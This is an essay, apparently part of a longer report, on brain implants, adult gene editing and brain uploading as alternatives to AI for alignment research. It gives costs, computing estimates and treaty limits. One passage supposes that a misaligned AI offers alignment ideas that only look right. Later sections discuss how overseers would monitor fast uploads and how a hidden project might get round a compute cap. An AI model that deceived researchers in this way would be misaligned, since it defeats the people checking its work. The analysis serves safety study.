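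### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that thinking is no faster than talking. They measure behaviour in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so someone typing ten characters a second conveys about ten bits a second. Rates are similar for feats of memory and perception that hardly involve the muscles.

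| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising random 0s and 1s | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

The senses take in about a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of them. Zheng and Meister think the bottleneck is that people can follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him as well.

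Critics have objected that the figure of 10 is only approximate and that it leaves out the unconscious control of the body. Zheng and Meister's own survey includes 39 bits a second for speech and up to 45 for reading. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 joint groups with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, agrees that counting unconscious movement would give a vastly higher rate. But he told The New York Times that the argument is "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include alignment research.

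Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in the question, argues that reading a slow signal can still take a very detailed recording, as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a few characters on a number plate. That is a good reason for companies to add electrodes, but it doesn't show that a person would have more to say. Similarly, Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a transfer rate of over 200 bits a second, which the company measured by playing sounds to sheep and decoding them from the animals' brains. That figure is the capacity of the device, not the speed of anyone's decisions.

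People might also think faster than their behaviour can show. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) leaves open how fast thought runs, but gives reasons to expect diminishing returns from better recording. A word may become active in the brain while a person is reading it, imagining it or deliberately holding it back, so the user has to confirm which words to send. That takes time however good the recording is.

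For research, though, the speed of output hardly matters. A 100-page paper has about 300,000 characters, or 300,000 bits at about one bit per character, so at 10 bits a second someone could type it in a little over eight hours. Its author may have needed a year to work out what to write, and an implant that transmitted thoughts a thousand times faster would shorten only the typing.

Writing to the brain would help more if it could install knowledge, but nobody knows how. For physical skills, Jiang explains, a pattern copied from one pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes. He leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier. An implant that let someone follow many lines of thought at once would be a real enhancement, but scientists don't know why people can follow only one. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold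 Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project why its scenario left out implants that add three or four standard deviations, a co-author replied that implants probably wouldn't deliver that much.

### Editing the adult brain

In December 2023 two writers using the names GeneSmith and kman published *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* on the forum LessWrong. They proposed editing the neurons of living adults to change many of the genetic variants that affect IQ. Many of the genes involved stay active after the brain has grown, so editing them might still improve how it works.

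The main obstacle is getting editing tools into the brain. An embryo starts as one cell, but an adult brain has billions of neurons behind a barrier that keeps out most large molecules in the blood. Doctors can enclose editing tools in tiny fat particles, but most of these end up in the liver when injected into the blood. That was useful in 2025, when doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disease by correcting one letter of his DNA. Harmless viruses can reach the brain, but they have little room for an editing tool, and the immune system tends to block a second dose.

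Suppose 200 edits would add 30 IQ points in an embryo. In an adult, the gain would be about 7.5 points if each edit reached half of the neurons and half of the variants mattered only while the brain was developing. If half of the chosen variants were also the wrong ones, the gain would be under 4 points.

Errors would also be harder to avoid. A laboratory can discard stem cells with editing mistakes, but it can't discard neurons in a living brain. With 200 edits in each of 86 billion neurons, an error rate of one per million edits would cause about 17 million unwanted changes. Most would probably do nothing, since each would affect a single cell, but a mistake that the editor repeated at the same site in the genome could affect much of the brain.

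In 2026 kman wrote that the proposal had been "very overly optimistic" and could not work without big breakthroughs in editing and delivery. He now thinks that enhancing adults is much harder than changing embryos, and that a small project couldn't make progress on the missing tools. He still wants a very large project to try to develop them, and is starting an organisation to map the possible methods.

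### People working with AI

Some people would say enhancement has already happened. A researcher with a good AI system can write code, search the literature and check calculations far faster than one without. Musk has described Neuralink's purpose as a connection that would make people "symbiotic with AI". In the discussion of *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a forum post about the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, one participant argues that connecting people to electronics would be faster than genetic enhancement and would raise intelligence much further. The participant prefers reversible connections, through devices that need no surgery.

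Advocates of human enhancement want to improve people's own judgement, which access to a tool doesn't ensure. Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students a chatbot based on GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students solved 48% more practice problems than students without it, but scored 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm. In the 2000s, a person working with a chess program could beat the same program playing alone, but today's programs are so strong that human advice is more likely to hurt than help. Human partners may likewise stop contributing to AI research once AI is good enough at it.

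The larger objection is that today's experts would still have to judge the AI's ideas, which MIRI thinks they can't do reliably. A misaligned AI could offer ideas that only look right, and a faster connection to someone's brain wouldn't help that person check them. Plan A involves accepting this risk, whereas supporters of enhancement want to avoid depending on the AI's honesty at all.

Merging with a more powerful AI would raise the same problem inside a person's head. Another participant in the forum discussion calls genetic enhancement a "safe-ish" way to gain a few standard deviations without fully understanding the brain, but considers merging with AI, without a proven method, about as bad an idea as building superintelligence in 2029. This objection applies much less to a researcher who uses an ordinary AI model and can stop at any time. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing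 models, so any enhanced researchers could use them too.

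## Copying a human brain into a computer

Uploading, or whole brain emulation, would copy a capable brain instead of improving one. Researchers would scan the brain of someone who already had the right abilities and run a working model of it on a computer. The model wouldn't need 25 years to grow up, and its owners could run several copies at once, day and night. MIRI's leaders prefer uploading to building AI, but nobody has emulated any animal's brain.

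*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the field's main survey, counts a model as an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. The report contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model might imitate the writer well, but if a user asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would have the memory itself.

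A project would have to go through five steps:

1. Preserve a brain and image it finely enough to see every connection.
2. Trace the neurons through the images to make a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
3. Work out how each neuron and connection behaves.
4. Run the model.
5. Check it against the living animal.

### Imaging the brain

Scanning destroys the brain, so the person must already be dead or be willing to die. Living brains can't be scanned in enough detail because light scatters after about a millimetre of tissue, and the best MRI scans are thousands of times too coarse. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain within a decade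 would take about 30,000 of these microscopes.

*Expansion microscopy* could be much cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells and stretches it to about 20 times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes can then see *synapses*, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. Technicians can also stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show.

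In 2025 one team imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain this way in six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical 2026 forum essay, estimates that faster optics could cut this to 16,000 years of microscope time and about $4 billion, against roughly $100 billion for electron microscopes. Its author worked with Anthropic's Claude and calls the figures rough. The optical estimate also depends on a combination of speed and sharpness that no microscope yet offers.

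A mistake at this stage could be permanent, because researchers would have no brain left to stain if they later discovered that an unstained protein was essential. They would want to complete the process on at least one whole mouse brain, and preferably several, before scanning a person.

### Tracing the wiring

Software follows each neuron from image to image, and people then correct its errors, such as splitting one neuron or joining two. Scientists mapped the first connectome, of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, entirely by hand. It took about 15 years to map some 300 neurons, at about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. For the fruit fly map of 2024, software traced most of the 140,000 neurons, and proofreaders spent 33 person-years correcting them. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron.

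Mouse neurons are far larger and more branched, and proofreading one can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, proofreading all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion, while the imaging would cost $200–300 million.

AI has since changed that calculation. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. The nonprofit E11 Bio makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, so software can tell neighbouring neurons apart by colour. Schons now thinks a first mouse connectome is possible for between $100 million and a few hundred million.

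The table shows how the work grows with brain size. The microscope times are based on the speed of current electron microscopes, and the costs are for a process in which software takes over nearly all the proofreading.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | about 450 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Raw images | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | over 2 billion terabytes |
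| Time on one electron microscope | 2 days | 80 years | 190,000 years |
| Cost of a connectome | a few hundred thousand dollars | $100 million to a few hundred million | about $100 billion |
| Mapped by late 2026 | the whole brain | 1 mm³, partly proofread | 1 mm³, barely proofread |

Schons extrapolated the human figure from the mouse. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) supports it by a different method, projecting a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain. But the assumption about proofreading is optimistic. Januszewski and Jain, who work on these tools at Google, write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that even a fly connectome still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

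The cubic millimetre of mouse brain whose wiring the MICrONS consortium published in 2025 comes from the part of the cortex that handles vision. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons in the living mouse. Few other datasets include both the wiring and the activity of the same brain, and the next step requires both.

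### Why a wiring map is not enough

A connectome is like a circuit diagram with every wire drawn in but no values for the components. Electron microscope images show where two neurons touch, but they reveal little about how strongly one affects the other or how easily each fires, because these depend on proteins that the images don't distinguish.

Neurons also influence each other without touching, by releasing chemicals that drift through the tissue. The worm's genome codes for more than 300 neuropeptides, which are just one kind of signalling chemical. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate worm neurons and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring.

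Researchers could fill in the missing values by recording every neuron in a living animal and adjusting the model until it matched the recordings. Nobody has recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The record for the worm is about half of its neurons, for a few minutes. In mice it is about a million neurons out of 70 million, sampled twice a second, which is too slow to catch individual signals. A single probe in a human patient has picked up about 100 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a complete recording of a human brain will never be possible.

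Their alternative is to study small animals in which scientists can measure both structure and activity, learn to predict activity from structure, and apply what they learn to a scanned human brain. Schons calls this approach speculative. One difficulty is that quite different settings can produce the same activity, so a model that matches every recording may still have the wrong settings.

As a brain learns, its synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours and weeks. Scientists can't follow these changes at full resolution in a living brain, because imaging at that resolution destroys the tissue. Most brain models therefore keep their synapses fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that a fixed emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories and would be useless as a researcher. If an emulation could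 learn but its learning rules were slightly wrong, its mood and judgement might change, as a person's can after long use of a drug, while it remained recognisable.

To find the rules by which synapses learn, laboratories could grow neurons, stimulate them and examine the results. The essay estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are necessary. Most of this would be a one-time expense, since people probably differ much more in their wiring than in how their synapses learn. A small advance came in September 2026, when a team that included Google researchers published a wiring map of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain and combined it with other data to explain how that circuit learns.

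### Forty years of the worm

Critics of uploading often point to the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists have had its connectome since 1986 and have mapped about ten more individuals since, yet no one has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl but not learn or follow a scent. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, responds to simple sensory signals and moves in a realistic zigzag. Both models have fixed synapses.

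Schons answers that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its width every second as it crawls, and no software can keep track of its neurons as it twists. When the worm moves freely, recordings capture less than a third of its neurons. Most of these neurons also don't seem to fire the sharp pulses that other animals' neurons do, so methods from other species don't work well on it.

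That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the worm proves emulation impossible. But it also suggests that each new species may need its own breakthroughs, which could delay human emulation, especially since scientists can experiment less on humans than on any other species.

### The "uploaded" fly

The best results so far have come from the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the new connectome into a working model of the fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. They adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons had the right effect on a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

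They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to tastes and touches, and what would happen if they switched particular neurons on or off. They compared 164 predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct. Wiring alone evidently explains a lot about simple reflexes such as feeding and grooming. But a real fly's brain is always active, while the model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. The model also cannot learn, and it leaves out hormones and moods.

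In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video showed a virtual insect walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. A few days later the company published a much more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

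| Part of the demonstration | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Sensing sugar and dust | Shiu's 2024 brain model, with real fly wiring |
| Steering, speed, grooming and feeding | A handful of the brain's output neurons (a fly has over 1,000 that carry commands to the body), with the size of their effects set by hand |
| Moving the legs | A separate program, trained to imitate walking flies |
| Vision | Simulated, but with almost no effect on behaviour |
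| Escaping from threats | Not connected to the body |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

So the company joined a simplified model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. The feeding and grooming are some evidence for the brain model, because they rely on circuits that Shiu's team had tested. An experiment published in response showed that the walking is much weaker evidence.

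Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes how a team at the University of Washington connected the worm's connectome to the fly's body. The team trained a small neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked like a fly, although a worm has no legs and its brain has nothing to do with walking. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, as agreeing that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". (Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 survey and owns shares in Eon.)

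A fair test has to examine the model's internal workings. Researchers can silence the same neuron in the model and in real animals and compare the effects, as Shiu's team did. They can also rewire the model at random and check whether it behaves just as well. ZAPBench, a standard test for larval zebrafish, gives a program ten seconds of a fish's brain activity and requires it to predict the next 30 seconds for over 70,000 neurons. Nobody could run a test like that on a human upload, because no one can record that much of a living person's brain and the scan would have destroyed the original.

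### Progress in 2026

Scientists extended the fly maps to the rest of the nervous system this year. In June a team published a map of the connections between the fly's central nervous system and its body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map shows that control is spread across many local circuits rather than concentrated in the brain. In September the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Google and others published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, turns the brain's commands into movement. Eon's model left it out, so these maps might let researchers replace some of the controls that Eon set by hand.

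Larval zebrafish are the most promising vertebrates because they are transparent and have only about 100,000 neurons. A group from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded activity in most of one fish's brain while it was alive and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons expected the finished connectome this year, but in September Januszewski and Jain described a preliminary release and said the fully proofread map was still to come.

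News about simulating larger brains is mostly about computing. In 2025 researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. They drew on databases of cell types and connections between regions, since nobody has a connectome of the mouse cortex. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai had already simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. Its model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, and the group estimated the wiring from an MRI scan. These projects show that computers can handle models of this size, but neither could reproduce a particular animal or person because no one had the data.

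### How much computing a brain needs

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation has to include. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed the possible levels of detail in their 2008 roadmap for the field and estimated the computing power each would need to run a human brain in real time. The last column converts their figures into H100 chips. An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second of the kind that brain models use, about a fifteenth of its speed on ordinary AI work.

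| What the model includes | FLOP per second | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 15 |
| Each neuron and its pulses | 10¹⁸ | 15,000 |
| Electrical currents within each neuron | 10²² | 150 million |
| Chemicals within each neuron | 10²⁵ | 150 billion |
| Proteins within each neuron | 10²⁶ | 1.5 trillion |
| Positions of groups of proteins | 10³⁰ | 15 quadrillion |

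An emulation at the first row's level of detail would almost certainly lose the person's memories, which depend on individual connections. One at the third row's level would already need several times more chips than the world has. If faithful emulation requires simulating the brain's chemistry, uploading is out of the question for the foreseeable future. Most researchers hope that a level of detail near the second row will be enough.

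Newer estimates fall there. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* starts from a model in the 2025 survey that divides each neuron into five parts. Running it would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, or about 200,000 H100s. Nearly all of that computation would go to updating every synapse 10,000 times a second, although most are idle at any moment. If the program updated a synapse only when a signal arrived, the total would fall to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP a second.

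Memory then becomes the limit. The state of all the synapses takes up 3 to 5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so even with some compression the essay estimates 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per person. Schons estimates about 20,000 for a human brain and 20 for a mouse brain. None of these models includes all the signalling chemicals or the brain's non-neuronal cells, so the true number could be much higher.

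An upload probably couldn't think much faster than a person either. To run in real time, all the chips have to finish each 0.1-millisecond step together, within 0.1 milliseconds. The calculations alone take about 0.011 milliseconds per step on 20,000 chips, which rules out ten times human speed, though five times might be possible, according to the essay. At $2 an hour per chip, one upload would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. A government could afford to run copies of a few exceptional people at that price, but not the large teams of tireless researchers that make uploading sound attractive.

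### When it could happen

Schons expects a well-tested emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that the costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay it until the 2090s. Januszewski and Jain give no date and say only that modelling the human brain remains out of reach.

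Even then, Schons expects the first human emulation to be a generic model without any individual's memories or personality, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Uploading a few wise alignment researchers would require copies of those specific people, with their training intact, which Schons treats as a further and more speculative step.

AI has already made tracing far cheaper, but Schons doubts that it will shorten the whole schedule much. Technicians still have to preserve, stain and image tissue, and many steps can't start until the previous one is finished. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the extreme case where superintelligent AI helps with everything. Laboratory neurons would still need one to three months to mature, chemical preparation would take weeks, and a mouse brain would have to be emulated first. The whole process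 would take about six months if nothing went wrong, but more realistically over a year.

A halt would rule out that fast route, because it depends on the kind of AI that a halt forbids. Researchers would be limited to today's AI and would be on something like Schons's schedule. If a halt began in 2027 and faced the same failure rate as before, it would have about a 15% chance of lasting the 20 years until the earliest plausible human emulation.

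More money might make emulation possible sooner. Fewer than 500 people work directly on it today, and a $100 billion connectome would cost about a thirtieth of what five technology companies have committed to spend, mostly on AI. According to the forum essay, spending on the scale of AI's would make a real difference, but uploads matter for AI safety mainly if there is a global moratorium, because otherwise AI would do the same work sooner and far more cheaply.

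### Uploads under a compute cap

The ban could also hinder uploading. A human upload would need roughly 600 to 2,500 times the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft treaty allows outside monitored sites, and even a mouse upload would exceed the limit, at about 20 chips. If someone managed to fit a human upload onto 16 H100s, it would run 280 to 930 times slower than real time, so a day of thought would take between nine months and two and a half years.

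An upload project would therefore have to run at a declared site, where it would resemble what inspectors are looking for. The proposed limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack would stop an upload as well as a training run, because the parts of a brain also communicate constantly. If each of the 86 billion neurons fired once a second, one signal in ten had to leave its rack, and each signal took four bytes, the racks would have to send 34 gigabytes a second between them. That would use up the allowance of 3,400 racks, but 20,000 chips would fill only a few hundred racks.

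Regulators would also have to decide whether an upload's learning counts as "training", since its synapses change as it runs, much as a model's weights change during training. If learning counts, the upload would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within 12 to 39 days and would have to stop.

A treaty that banned AGI but allowed uploads would need an exception, which would be dangerous because a site with 20,000 H100s could do a forbidden training run in less than a day. Other countries would have to trust that the host never switched the chips from running uploads to training AI. Specialised hardware might help. Intel's Hala Point, a machine built to imitate networks of neurons, is probably much less useful for training language models. But it holds only 128 billion synapses, so a human brain, with about 170 trillion, would need more than 1,300 of these machines.

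A stricter ban would leave room for fewer uploads. If governments scrapped all but a million AI chips, all the remaining chips together could run only about 50 uploads.

Cheaters could also use the technology. In the discussion of *Plan A*, one reader worries that a hidden project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could raise a simulated brain at 100 times human speed and then improve it into a superintelligence. If each upload needs 20,000 chips, that project could run about 75 uploads, but at far below 100 times human speed. It would also need to steal a copy of a brain scan or make its own, which takes a laboratory with thousands of microscopes.

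The reader's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation needed to match the brain's abilities. Emulating the brain's cells would take a few hundred times more. If someone compressed an upload that far by training a neural network to reproduce its behaviour, the network could run on 16 H100s without anyone having to declare it. But it would then be an artificial neural network with human-level abilities, which the ban is supposed to prevent.

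## Whether enhanced humans or uploads would be safer than AI

Even if a halt lasted long enough for genetic enhancement or uploading to work, people would need a reason to trust enhanced humans or uploads more than AI. Nick Bostrom gave the usual reason in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he described an approach he called *augmentation*. Researchers would start with a mind that already has good motives and make it more capable, rather than try to build good motives into a new mind. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's notes on the book, gives brain emulations as the example, because they would probably have human desires, at least at first.

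The argument has four premises:

1. Some people have motives good enough for others to trust them with far greater abilities.
2. Their motives would survive the increase in ability.
3. Everyone else could keep enough control to notice and correct mistakes.
4. Nobody knows how to give an AI motives as good.

The premises matter most if enhanced people become the superintelligence themselves, because then nobody may be able to overrule them. If they only work on alignment, others can still refuse to build what they design.

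### Human motives

Bostrom's first concern is that people "can be untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel". A project could choose its candidates carefully, but good behaviour without power is weak evidence of how someone will behave with it. George Washington gave up command of a victorious army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797. But Robert Mugabe took office in Zimbabwe in 1980 promising reconciliation, and within three years his soldiers were killing thousands of civilians in Matabeleland.

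Choosing clever candidates wouldn't solve this. The psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. They averaged about 128, and Hermann Göring scored 138.

Supporters can reply that humans only have to be safer than AI. Even a cruel ruler usually wants subjects, whereas a misaligned AI might have no use for people. This is a good reply to people who mainly fear extinction, but it does much less to answer Wei Dai's worry about unwise humans with godlike power. A tyrant with superhuman abilities might also never lose power.

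### Enhanced children

The term "augmentation" does not quite fit genetic enhancement, because an embryo has no motives to preserve. The child would develop its own motives, with a human brain and a human upbringing. This is reassuring for a gain of 30 IQ points, since millions of people already have IQs of 130 or more, and they have the usual mixture of virtues and faults.

Larger gains in intelligence would go beyond anyone's experience. Bostrom warns that biological enhancement might subtly affect motivation, and a variant that raises IQ could also change temperament. The reassuring data on ADHD and autism don't cover children with gains that large.

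Enhanced humans would be fairly easy for other people to keep under control. They would take about 20 years to grow up, surrounded by parents, teachers and friends. They would think at roughly human speed, and nobody could copy them. A few thousand of them would live among eight billion other people, under the same laws. If the first hundred grew up callous, governments could stop making more.

That safeguard works only if governments wait for the results. Ten years of observation would catch many illnesses but show little about how someone handles adult responsibility, so checking character would add perhaps another decade to an already slow plan. A government could also use the same tools to select for obedience, though genetic scores currently predict personality very poorly, which gives some protection against this.

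In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an online essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes shares the worry that enhanced people would get better at building dangerous AI as well as at aligning it. An effective halt would weaken this objection by restricting the dangerous work.

### How an upload's motives could change

An upload would inherit a person's motives only if the copy reproduced the parts of the brain's workings that produce them. A copy could easily preserve a person's skills but lose some of their character. For example, dopamine agonists, a common treatment for Parkinson's disease, give some patients compulsive urges to gamble, shop or eat, and patients can have these urges while reasoning normally. In a study of about 3,000 patients, 17% of those taking the drugs had such a problem, compared with 7% of those not taking them.

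*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a reason to expect this kind of error in uploads. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. But antidepressants change how people process emotion, and changing one amino acid in an enzyme measurably affects their style of thinking. The essay therefore argues that small errors might leave an upload "effectively drunk or insane".

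Machine learning could make the problem worse. Researchers will not be able to measure everything in a brain, so they will be tempted to train a program to fill the gaps. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that it is much easier to find a component that works than the one a human brain uses. The result might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as it learns in ways no human does.

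Testing could catch some of this. Friends could question the upload, and researchers could compare its answers with the person's writings. But the original person would be dead, and a fault in how the upload learned might take months to appear.

Making the upload much more intelligent would then be a far larger change than any drug produces. Bostrom grants that people have long experience of human strengths and weaknesses, but that experience covers people as they are, not modified versions of them. He suggests that competent programmers might be able to design an AI that is easier to understand than an altered upload. A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* similarly prefers to start from an engineered AI after years of testing, because its makers could trace its values and safeguards.

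That comparison is too favorable to today's AI, since nobody designs its values line by line or can read them from its weights. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues more modestly that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and that by the time uploads exist, researchers will have spent far more effort testing AI than testing uploads. How much that testing helps depends on whether companies act on the results.

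### Life at 1,000 times human speed

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the most detailed account of a society of uploads. Hanson expects a typical upload, or "em", to think about 1,000 times as fast as a person, so it would experience about 2.7 years every calendar day. The table compares this with five times human speed, roughly the upper limit of the previous section's estimates.

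| Time on the calendar | Experience at 5 times human speed | Experience at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| A minute | 5 minutes | 17 hours |
| Overnight, 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. | 3 days | 1.8 years |
| A day | 5 days | 2.7 years |
| A weekend, Friday evening to Monday morning | 13 days | 7 years |
| A year | 5 years | 1,000 years |

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience almost two years unsupervised while its overseer was home for the night. Watching it around the clock would be little better. If the upload wrote 1,000 words in each of its own days, it would produce a million words in each of ours. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through 120,000, so it would take nine people just to read one upload's notes, with almost no time to think about them. In a conversation, the upload would wait nearly seven minutes, by its own clock, for each word the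 overseer spoke.

Overseers could slow down or pause an upload, which nobody can do to an enhanced person, but they would then lose the benefit of its speed. They could instead have other uploads monitor it at the same speed, but they would have to trust those uploads.

Nobody knows what such a life would do to a mind. An upload copied at the age of 40 would pass a subjective age of 122, the oldest anyone has reached, after 30 days. In the discussion of *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, one participant thinks that even an ordinary human who lived for centuries might end up with different values, since no one has ever lived that long. Uploads could keep one another company, but they would have almost no contact with ordinary people. After a year, they would have about a thousand years of their own history.

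At five times human speed, these problems mostly disappear. A supervisor could check on the upload every few days of its life, and the upload, with some patience, could talk to people. A government that wanted safe uploads could limit their speed by law, although anyone racing a rival would want to lift the limit.

### Copying and deleting

In *The Age of Em*, most uploads are copies of fewer than a thousand people, the ones whose work employers value most. Many copies are made only for a task of a few hours, then end or retire to a slower speed. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) explains why employers would want this.

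An employer could save an upload when it was rested and interested in the work, then start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold. Employers could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, or change their software to imitate the effects of drugs and surgery. They would keep the most productive copies and delete the rest. Shulman expects most of the software changes to impair the copies or make them mentally ill.

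Many people would resist deletion, so employers would prefer uploads who accept it. Shulman uses the term *superorganism* for a group of related copies that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In an open market, superorganisms would undercut everyone else and take over. A country that banned them might fall behind one that didn't.

The same methods could make uploads easier to trust than living people, for whom no comparable guarantee is possible. Testers could put thousands of copies through staged temptations, examine their software while they decided, and then use only fresh copies of a version that passed. Deleting each copy after a short time would prevent its values from drifting.

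Regularly resetting uploads to a tested saved state would be most useful for guards and inspectors. A researcher reset to the same state every week could never build on a year of work. Project leaders could save a new version after each advance, but testers would then have to check every new version. A dictator could use the same procedure to find the most loyal version of a secret policeman.

One of Shulman's suggestions would help enforce a ban on AI. Rival governments could send joint teams of uploads into each other's most secret sites. The teams could send out only short public messages reporting a violation, and would then return to the state saved before the inspection, forgetting what they had seen. Governments that now refuse inspections for fear of spying would have much less reason to refuse.

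### Theft

Anyone who stole an upload would have a skilled worker who could not run away. The thief could try a different threat or argument on each of a thousand copies until one gave in, and could edit the copies that didn't.

An upload would at least be harder to steal than an AI model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a description of one brain's wiring would take up about 2 million gigabytes. Sending that much data through a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would take more than six years. Physically stealing it would require over 80 hard drives of 24 terabytes each, while a trillion-weight AI model fits on one.

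*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) suggests that the safety of uploads would depend a lot on computer security. If owners can protect their computing power, uploads look comparatively safe, and researchers should publish their methods openly. If computing power is easy to steal, uploads could destabilise relations between states, and open methods might make things worse. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expected computers to be secure enough for openness, but that looks much less likely after the Hugging Face break-in.

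They also concluded that uploads would be safer if they arrived sooner, because slower computers would make the change more gradual. A long halt could therefore make the change more sudden if chips keep accumulating. At 20,000 H100s per upload, a world stock of 200 million could run only 10,000 uploads, too few to overwhelm people. If researchers learned to run an upload on a single chip, the same stock could run 200 million.

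### Power and inequality

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Shulman points out that a ruler could fill an army, a police force and a civil service with copies of one loyal person, and replace the copies before they developed doubts. With one copy for each resident, the state could watch everyone. Such a force could protect a democratic constitution or impose permanent totalitarianism.

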